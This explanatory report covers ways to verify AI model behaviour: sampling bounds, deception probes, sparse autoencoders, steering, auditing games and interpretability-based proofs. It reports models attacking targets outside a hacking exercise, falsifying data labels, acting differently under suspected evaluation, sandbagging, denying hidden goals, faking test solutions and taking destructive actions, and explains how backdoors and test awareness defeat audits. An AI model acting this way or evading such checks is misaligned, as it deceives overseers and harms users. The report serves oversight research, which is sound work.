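# Verifying the behaviour of large AI models with internal access and interactive proofs

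## What verifying a model's behaviour means, and what internal access adds

Verifying the behaviour of an AI model means checking a claim about what the model does, to a stated standard, without relying on the word of whoever makes the claim. Most such claims come from developers, who may say that a model refuses certain requests, answers a class of questions correctly, or keeps within the permissions its users gave it. Regulators, customers, outside evaluators and the developers' own safety staff have reason to check these claims. Two fields of research offer ways to do so. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model while it runs. Complexity theorists, who study how much work different problems take, have shown how a weak but trusted party can question a stronger, untrusted one under rules that make a lie hard to sustain.

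### The four parts of a checkable claim

The statement "this model is safe" is too vague to check. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead estimate the probability that a model M shows a specified behaviour on an input x drawn from a distribution D. This is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where C equals 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

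Besides a property and a set of inputs, the claim needs a tolerance, which is the largest error or failure rate it allows, and a confidence level, which limits how often the checking procedure may give a wrong verdict. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, illustrates both with a sale. A seller asks $1,000,000 for a model and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set, and the buyer has to decide whether to accept. The definition Shafer uses gives the buyer's procedure a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the buyer must either reject or end up with a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in its class.

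A complete claim might be that, in conversations resembling last month's traffic, a customer-service model reveals another customer's address less than once in a million times, and that the test behind this claim would pass a worse model at most 5% of the time. Changing any one part gives a different claim. A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September, shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises inside a simulation and counted the runs in which it attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

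The inputs and the tolerance together also determine what kind of evidence could support a claim. Some claims must hold on every input, so their tolerance is zero. One counterexample refutes such a claim, and tests can establish it only if they cover every possible input. Testing every input is rarely feasible. The small language models that Wu and Hilton study have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 7 × 10^46 possible inputs of just ten tokens.

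Claims about an average take far less work to check. Nearly 400 labelled examples are enough to place an accuracy near 80% to within four percentage points at 95% confidence. But a model that does something disastrous once in a million inputs has practically the same accuracy as one that never does. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that low-probability events eventually become certain when a model is used at large scale. At ten million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about ten times a day. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) make a related point in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, noting that machine learning mostly optimises expected loss, although for safety-critical systems one would rather minimise worst-case loss.

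### What queries alone can establish

Black-box access means that a checker can only send queries to a model and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often see only a model's outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning, and get days rather than weeks. UK AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

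The number of queries a checker makes limits how low a failure rate it can rule out. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the checker draws n independent inputs from D. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). To rule out a rate of p or more at 95% confidence, the checker needs that chance to be at most 0.05, so pn must be at least ln 20, or about 2.996. The checker therefore needs about 3/p samples with no failures, which is 3 million for a failure rate of one in a million. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this only to 4.6 million, but ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many samples.

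The same rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Apollo Research ran GPT-6 Astra 20,000 times on a simulated research task in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and it found no falsified labels. That bounds the rate at 3/20,000, or 0.015%, for prompts of that kind. In 10,000 baseline runs, Astra falsified labels 17 times. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model, and its monitoring system raised no flags at the highest severity. If the tasks count as independent draws, such flags occur less than about once in 18,000 tasks. The rate of actual failures could be higher, because the monitoring system assesses what a model wrote and did, and any failure it misses is counted as a success.

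Measuring the probability of very rare outputs by sampling takes a huge number of inputs, even for tiny models. Wu and Hilton wanted true probabilities for outputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, so they ran each of their models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. An output at the rare end of that range occurs roughly four times in a sample of that size. Such an output almost never appears in a sample of 2^16 (65,536) inputs, and a count of zero doesn't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

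Counting failures in a random sample misses behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Someone who tampers with a model's training can give it a backdoor, so that it behaves well until a particular phrase appears. If the tokens of an input were drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 48,262, a given three-token phrase would appear at a given position about once in 10^14 inputs. The model passes the 3-million-sample test, and this result is correct, because its failure rate under D is below one in a million. But when someone who knows the phrase types it, the inputs come from a new distribution, under which the failure rate is 1. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) among the failures that black-box methods do not reliably detect.

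A similar problem arises when a model behaves differently under test, even if nobody has planted anything. Apollo Research found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. More samples would not fix this, because they don't reduce the difference between test inputs and real ones. Even three billion test samples, which would make the bound 3/n very tight, would bound only the rate of misbehaviour on test inputs.

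### What lies inside a model

White-box access lets an evaluator see the model's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues also include gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect another, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is a partial view of the internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), grey-box and white-box access for third parties are "currently highly limited".

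Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward step works on each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vectors already there. This running total is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In the simplest setting, the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

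A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the values it computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with the input. Wu and Hilton's models have one, two or four layers and use vectors of 512 numbers. Each model's unembedding alone has 512 × 48,262 weights, or about 25 million.

A checker with access to a model's internals can restate a claim about its output as a claim about its activations. Parulekar and Liu write the event "the model outputs token t" as a condition on the last activation before the unembedding, which must lie in the region where t has the largest logit. This turns a question about an astronomical number of token strings into one about where a vector of 512 numbers lies.

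Internal access helps because activations carry information even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that in 65,536 runs a certain token never has the highest logit, and that its logit is on average 10 below the highest, with a standard deviation of 2. The sampling rule shows only that the token has the highest logit on fewer than about 1 in 22,000 inputs. But for that to happen, the gap would have to be five standard deviations below its mean, and if the gap follows a normal distribution, the probability is about 3 in 10 million. Unlike sampling, this estimate assumes that the distribution stays normal that far from the mean. Nothing in the runs confirms this, and Parulekar and Liu stress that activations in language models have heavy tails with large outliers.

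Some researchers hope that internals will also expose triggers directly. In *Interpretability*, part of its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether a model contains enough information for an investigator to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously. It also proposes combining interrogation with probes, which are small classifiers that read activations. A question can target one specific statement, and a probe might then detect from the activations that the model is lying. UK AISI lists both as open problems.

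Interest in internal evidence grew more urgent in 2026, as the chain of thought became a weaker substitute for it. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* of 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and stressed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading it.

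### Questioning an untrusted prover

A checker who cannot trust a system's answers can also try to make lying unprofitable. In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages about some input, and the verifier ends by accepting or rejecting the claim that the input has a certain property. The prover may be far more powerful than the verifier, and it may cheat. Hammond and Adam-Day give the standard definition, which goes back to work by Goldwasser and colleagues in 1985 and sets two conditions:

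- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever strategy the prover follows.

The two error probabilities must add up to less than 1. A verifier who ignores the prover and accepts with a fixed probability has error probabilities that add up to exactly 1, so the requirement excludes procedures in which the verifier learns nothing from the exchange.

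The classic example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover who wants to show that two graphs are isomorphic can hand over the relabelling. Showing that they are not isomorphic is harder, because the claim covers every possible relabelling. Twenty points already allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them, and nobody knows a form of short written proof that works for all such pairs. A conversation does work:

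1. The verifier flips a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph it came from.
4. The verifier rejects if the answer is wrong, and otherwise starts again with a fresh coin and a fresh shuffle.

A path (four points in a row) and a star (one centre joined to three other points) are both graphs with four points and three lines. Shuffling the labels never turns one into the other, because only the star has a point with three lines. An honest prover looks for that point and answers correctly every time, so completeness is perfect (ε_c = 0).

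Now suppose the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic. A shuffled copy of one then looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the graph the prover receives carries no information about the coin. However much computing power it has, the prover guesses right with probability 1/2. It passes all 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

Sampling would do badly here, because a single match anywhere among the 2.4 × 10^18 relabellings would refute the claim. A checker who tried 3 million at random and found no match would learn only that matches make up less than one in a million of the total. Twenty rounds of questioning cover all the relabellings. The verifier does little more than shuffle labels, never looks inside the prover, and depends only on keeping its coin flips secret. Interactive proofs also exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial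 amount of memory, if the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier's running time grows only polynomially with the input.

This is hard to apply to AI models because "harmless", unlike "isomorphic", has no exact definition. In Hammond and Adam-Day's example, a weaker, trusted system checks a stronger system's code against a specification in ordinary language, which is impractical to translate into formal logic. Their verifier has to learn its strategy from labelled examples, so how well it resists a cheating prover has to be determined partly by experiment. Debate, in which two provers argue for opposing claims before a weaker judge, is another attempt to verify claims that rest on human judgement.

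### Two kinds of scale

A verification method can "scale" with the size of the model or with the difficulty of the task for the person checking. A method that goes through every weight takes more computation as the network grows, even when the task is trivial. When the task is hard, the person checking may be unable to judge an answer even after reading all of it.

The resources needed to inspect a model and the difficulty of understanding what it does are separate problems. Inspecting a huge model that sorts lists takes a lot of resources, but anyone can check a sorted list. A small network that plays chess better than any human takes comparatively few resources to inspect, but the inspector may still not understand why a move is good. UK AISI worries that current interpretability techniques take too many resources and that future systems may use concepts alien to people. It suggests using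 superhuman chess to test the second problem.

In the graph protocol, the verifier accepts a correct answer to a problem it could not have solved, and its work per round does not depend on the prover's computing power. But the claim it checks is about two graphs it already holds. When the claim is about the prover's own behaviour over millions of inputs, the verifier has to get evidence about that behaviour, and the size of the model becomes a problem again.

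## Looking for evidence in a model's activations

An evaluator with white-box access can look in a model's activations for evidence about its behaviour. Suppose the claim is that a customer-service model does not lie to its users. The evaluator first has to define lying precisely enough to label examples of it. Researchers mostly count a model's statement as a lie when the model believes it to be false. They infer the belief from other evidence, such as the answer the model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to answer differently.

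### Training a probe

The evaluator then collects activations from examples with known labels. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). The evaluator places an instruction to be honest or to deceive before short factual statements and cuts off the last five words of each statement. The evaluator then records the activations in one layer of the residual stream at the last five remaining tokens. Each recorded vector h gets the label y = 1 if the instruction was to deceive and y = 0 if it was to be honest.

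A linear probe turns such a vector into a score between 0 and 1:

s(h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the sum of −y ln s(h) − (1 − y) ln(1 − s(h)) over the examples, which penalises confident mistakes most. For a toy model with two activations, if training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1, then h = (1.5, 0.5) would score σ(1.5), or about 0.82. A probe on a large model does the same calculation with thousands of activations. Cooney and colleagues also tried different layers and larger classifiers, and used a separate validation set to pick the best combination.

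The evaluator needs a threshold to decide which scores to flag. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary, harmless responses and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. With 1,000 such responses, ten exceed the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Mistakes in setting the threshold can change a study's main result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after correcting it they measured a detection rate of 73.2%.

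The last step is to test the probe on a different kind of data, because a probe trained on instructed lies may only have learned to recognise the instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One of these models assumes that its user is female and chooses feminine verb forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest statements it does not flag) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on the trained lies, where guessing would score 0.5. A new probe, which reads activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to select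 the lies.

The AUROC, another measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. For the first probe it fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75. The scores therefore still partly separated the trained lies from honest statements, but the threshold set on ordinary responses was in the wrong place. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model has no labelled lies to use to correct the threshold.

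### What a flag is worth

If a probe has a hit rate of 73.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one response in 1,000 is a lie, only about 7% of the responses it flags are lies. Among 100,000 responses, it flags about 73 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest responses. If lies are ten times rarer, the share of correct flags drops to 0.7%. For half the flags to be correct at the original base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.07%.

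A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a response is a lie from 0.1% to about 7%, which helps investigators decide where to look. If a second probe with the same error rates also flagged the response, the chance would rise to 84% if the two probes' mistakes were independent. But two probes that read the same activations probably make many of the same mistakes. A different kind of evidence, such as a prompt that makes the suspected behaviour appear, is better confirmation.

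How much an auditor can learn from the absence of a flag depends on the hit rate for the kind of lie in question. With the numbers above, an unflagged response has a 0.03% chance of being a lie, down from 0.1%. But a balanced accuracy of 0.52 with a false-positive rate of 1% implies a hit rate of only 5%. An unflagged response then has a 0.096% chance of being a lie, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the missing flag.

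The same problem affects a bound on the failure rate. If investigators check every flag among n independent samples and confirm no failures, the 95% bound is about 3/(nr), where r is the hit rate. For 3 million samples, the bound is 1.4 in a million when r is 0.732 and 20 in a million when r is 0.05. When r is unknown, there is no bound, because r could be close to zero. Measuring r is hard for the cases that matter most because, as Cooney and colleagues point out, researchers can only build test cases from lies they can already verify in some other way.

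### More data and larger probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more favourable picture. The researchers studied how far better training data and larger probes could improve the method. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, each labelled by whether it contains a "knowing falsehood", meaning a statement the model believes to be false. The truth usually appears earlier in the conversation or is common knowledge, so the labels do not depend on which model is being tested. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an added follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

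The researchers trained four kinds of probe. The simplest averages linear probes over several layers, and the largest, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested all four on AI agents working through simulated office and coding tasks. In some runs the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task, and the probe had to flag the steps that served that task. After each step the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's score after the answer "No" with its score after the answer "Yes".

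Accuracy kept improving as training data was added, up to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. Probe size mattered less than the amount of data. On most of the larger models the four probe designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another, but on Kimi K3 the axial probe reached 0.98 while the averaged linear probes reached 0.89.

The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 98.0% on the BashArena tasks. The strongest black-box monitors, language models that read the agent's actions, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the main monitor. Probes also cost far less to run. However, the monitors were not given the agent's chain of thought, and the researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data.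 In BashArena they also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions gave false positives in long runs, and a developer may not know in advance what to ask about.

The harder test used falsehoods that a model tells about itself, which nobody can identify from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They tested whether a probe could separate a model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it did not have. The probe's AUROC was 90.4% to 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for the two with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 63% for the one trained to underperform at mathematics.

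These figures are well above those of Cooney and colleagues, but most of them measure how well the scores separate, so an auditor would still need a threshold. A simpler baseline, which used no probe and compared the model's own probabilities for an admission and a denial, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the axial probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. When they put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%. The explanation is plausible, but an auditor who attributes every miss to a missing belief could never discover that the probe had failed.

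### Truth, belief and intent

One objection is that a deception probe might track whether a statement is true, or what the user believes, rather than an intent to deceive. It could also respond to something more superficial. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that harmless habits such as using double negatives set off deception probes.

The tests with hidden goals partly answer the objection. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal in the same words, but only one was lying. The axial probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. Nothing about the wording or the user differed, so neither can explain the result.

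It is harder to tell whether the probe tracks truth or belief, because the denial was false in one case and true in the other. Better evidence comes from another of the eight models, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The goal is still in the weights when a free user asks, so a probe that tracked the truth should have flagged those denials too. The probe seems to track something closer to what the model represents as true of itself in that conversation. A test that used only free-user conversations would therefore have missed the goal.

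An evaluator could separate the model's belief from the user's by varying them independently. A probe that tracks the model's belief should flag the model as dishonest when it knowingly repeats a user's mistake, but not when it correctly contradicts the user.

Hollinsworth and colleagues concede the point about intent. They set out to detect knowing falsehoods and do not claim to detect true statements that mislead. How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will help auditors find problems alongside other tools, from a "strong hope", that they will support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". A signal that only correlates with lying can be enough for the weak hope. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach of current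 methods, and the newer results do not provide the error rates on unfamiliar models that it would need.

### Features and steering

A probe can only look for a property that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are a way to look without a list of suspects. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of many "features", of which only a few are active at once:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d

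ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction of h and the second penalises using many features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "deception". The label is a hypothesis, and may no longer fit when those inputs are paraphrased. The features do not capture the remainder, h − ĥ, so an audit based on them will miss any information there.

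A transcoder uses the same equations as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the output of a feed-forward step from that step's input x. Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_i, where MLP(x) is the real output and ŷ = W_d f + b_d is computed from features f of x. A transcoder can therefore stand in for part of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point. Both are replacement networks, and what an auditor can conclude from them is limited by how faithful they are to the model.

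Even an accurate label shows only that a feature accompanies a behaviour. Steering tests whether the feature has a causal effect. The evaluator replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength, and checks whether the behaviour changes. A random vector of the same length is a useful control, because any large change to the activations can disturb a model. The direction can also come from pairs of prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) subtracted activations for dishonest responses from those for honest ones and added the difference at every token in layer 40. This changed what the models said about themselves, but they often confessed to faults they did not have.

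A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that a model is close to putting into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is named after the matrix of derivatives that relates small changes in activations to changes in output. The lens averages each activation's causal effect on later outputs over many contexts, according to the blog summary *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). The concepts it finds form a set the researchers call the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

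An auditor might use the lens to find a plan that a model has not written down. But Anthropic reports that the J-space is not involved in most of what a model does. When the researchers blocked it, the model still conversed normally, though it lost its more complex reasoning abilities. The lens might therefore never reveal an unwanted behaviour that, like grammar or simple recall, does not depend on the J-space.

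### Audits with a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored it during training. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes a rerun of the game with AI agents instead of human teams. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and using the interpretability tools were both key to winning.

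Taylor and colleagues set a harder task, in which a team had to say which of five models were sandbagging (hiding their abilities during tests). Three of the five were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, write prompts and use probes, but not train the models. It classified one model correctly. The probes flagged a real sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the team found their results hard to trust. In the second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Training on one correct answer brought out the sandbaggers' full abilities, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

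AuditBench extends the method to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if at least one of the agent's ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was a black-box one in which a second model wrote varied fragments of text for the target to continue, and it raised success to 58.0%. Steering the target towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the target made false confessions that led the agent to investigate problems that did not exist.

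The effect of white-box tools depended on how the model had been trained. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their faulty behaviour from documents describing it and had received only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

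The agent often failed to identify a model's hidden behaviour even when it had found a relevant feature. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features about AI regulation, and the agent found the model's hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. In another, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and never discovered that the model was faking solutions to pass tests. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults like these, which were planted by narrow training, may be easier to find than faults that emerge on their own.

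### Internal tests in system cards

Developers already use some of these tools before releasing a model, when nobody knows what there is to find. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low and presents behavioural evidence first. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls an automated audit over thousands of simulated scenarios the company's most comprehensive alignment test. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API (the interface for sending a model queries). It studied whether the model could speed up AI research and did not assess its alignment.

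Several of Anthropic's other cards from 2026 report internal tests. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card. An automated system sampled transcripts during training, picked out those in which features for deception, distress or similar concepts were in the top 1% of activity, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour, according to *Section 4b* of the same notes. This cut-off selects transcripts even if nothing is wrong, so it helps investigators decide what to read but does not measure how often the model misbehaves.

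Anthropic has also used steering to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In February, the company suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, and the model cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions, according to a passage from the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Mowshowitz adds that steering reduced the model's written mentions of being tested more than its unstated awareness of being tested. The technology site All Things How reports that the same intervention increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

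In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used internal evidence to interpret behaviour it had already seen. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. If so, the actions were not simple mistakes. The finding is weaker if the same internal signs often appear during harmless actions.

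## Turning an explanation of a model into a proof about its accuracy

Probes and features can suggest how a model works, but they guarantee nothing about untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee that would not require running every input. They worked out how the weights of a small transformer produce its answers, then used that explanation to prove that the model has at least a certain accuracy. Most earlier formal verification of neural networks proved narrower properties, such as that a model's output stays stable near a given input.

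### What a compact proof consists of

The first part of a compact proof is a program C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second part is a mathematical argument that, for every model M with the same architecture,

C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M on the input distribution D.

The researchers then run C on the model they care about. If C returns 0.95, the model's accuracy is at least 95%, and the record of the run completes the proof. That record is much longer than the mathematical argument, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the computation that C needs.

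The explanation of the weights guides the design of C, but the inequality has to hold even for models that the explanation describes badly. A wrong explanation can therefore lower the accuracy that can be guaranteed, but it cannot make the guarantee false. The argument treats the weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Gross and colleagues leave this remaining gap to future work.

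Gross and colleagues grade an explanation by how close its bound comes to the true accuracy and how little computation the bound takes. Both criteria are needed because a program that always returns 0 satisfies the inequality but is useless, and running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Their main example is a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, which should output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

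A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences, which takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of sequences by 64.

The model is simple enough that its weight matrices can be multiplied together in advance to give three tables of 64 × 64 numbers:

- A(q, t) is the attention score of the number t when the last number in the sequence is q.
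- V(t, c) is what full attention to t would add to the logit of the answer c.
- D(q, c) is what the last number q adds directly to the logit of c.

For a sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the model computes

α_i = e^(A(t₄, t_i)) / Σ_j e^(A(t₄, t_j)), logit(c) = Σ_i α_i V(t_i, c) + D(t₄, c)

Two smaller tables describe the effect of position, which hardly matters. When the researchers removed position from the attention scores, average accuracy was 99.93%.

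The tables show that the model finds the largest number by attending to it and copying it. The score A rises by about 1.24 for each step up in t, whatever the last number is, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. In almost every row of V, the largest entry is the one where c = t, so the model copies whatever it attends to. The method works easily when the largest number is much larger than the others, but in the sequence 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention.

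### The cubic proof

The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes an average. Suppose the largest number in a sequence is 40 and the last is 12. If the model answers correctly when the two remaining positions both hold 5, and also when they both hold 17, it should answer correctly when they hold one 5 and one 17, because an average is never worse than its worst component. In its simplest form, this argument proves only that accuracy is at least 0%, since the worst possible average gives the 40 no weight. Gross and colleagues prove a version restricted to a set of attention patterns that includes every pattern the model can produce.

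The program then only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For each combination, it assumes the least favourable order. That leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million. The proof is "cubic" because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

To turn these checks into a bound, the program counts the sequences they cover. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences with one 40, a final 12 and two free positions, because the 40 can be in any of three places and each free position can hold any number from 0 to 39. If the model passes the check for 35 of the numbers in that range, the proof certifies 3 × 35² = 3,675 sequences. The program counts the other 1,125 as errors, even if the model answers most of them correctly.

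The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average and takes about 2^25 (34 million) operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force. Much of the saving comes from computing the tables once and reusing them. The proof fails to certify about 790,000 sequences, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong.

Sampling would give a tighter bound. A typical model makes two or three mistakes in 3,000 random sequences, which shows at 95% confidence that its accuracy is above about 99.7%. But the proof identifies families of sequences on which the model is certain to be right, so unlike a sample, it also gives a bound for any other distribution over the same sequences. That bound may be poor if the distribution favours sequences outside those families.

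The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with input length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy and takes under two minutes.

### Sub-cubic proofs

The program can't run in less than cubic time if it checks every combination of three numbers, so Gross and colleagues constructed 100 variants that use more of the explanation instead.

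The model pays little attention to small numbers, so the program can treat them as a group. It picks a gap g and assumes that any attention paid to numbers at least g below the largest does as much harm as the worst of those numbers could. If the model still answers correctly, the program certifies the whole group at once. The program also handles the last number separately, replacing its actual D(q, c) with the most harmful value that any last number could give, which removes one number from the combination.

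Bounding terms separately can make a bound much looser. Suppose a total is f + g, and both depend on a number y. When y = 1, f is 0 and g lies between 9 and 11. When y = 2, f is 10 and g lies between −1 and 1. The true minimum of the total is 9, but adding the separate minimums of f and g gives −1. Moving the average of g for each y into f fixes this. The new f is 10 in both cases and what remains of g is never below −1, so the separate minimums now add up to 9. This "mean+diff trick" raised the bound of the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

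A further step simplifies the attention table. Since A depends almost entirely on t, one column of numbers multiplied by one row (a "rank-one" approximation) captures nearly all of it. The program then has to bound only the remainder.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
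| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Rank-one attention | 67.5% | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Rank-one attention, cheaper bound on the remainder | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |

### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much of the model a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free parameters needed to fully describe the model's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is correct. If the proof treats part of the model as a black box that takes one of 64 inputs and returns two numbers, that part adds 128 dimensions.

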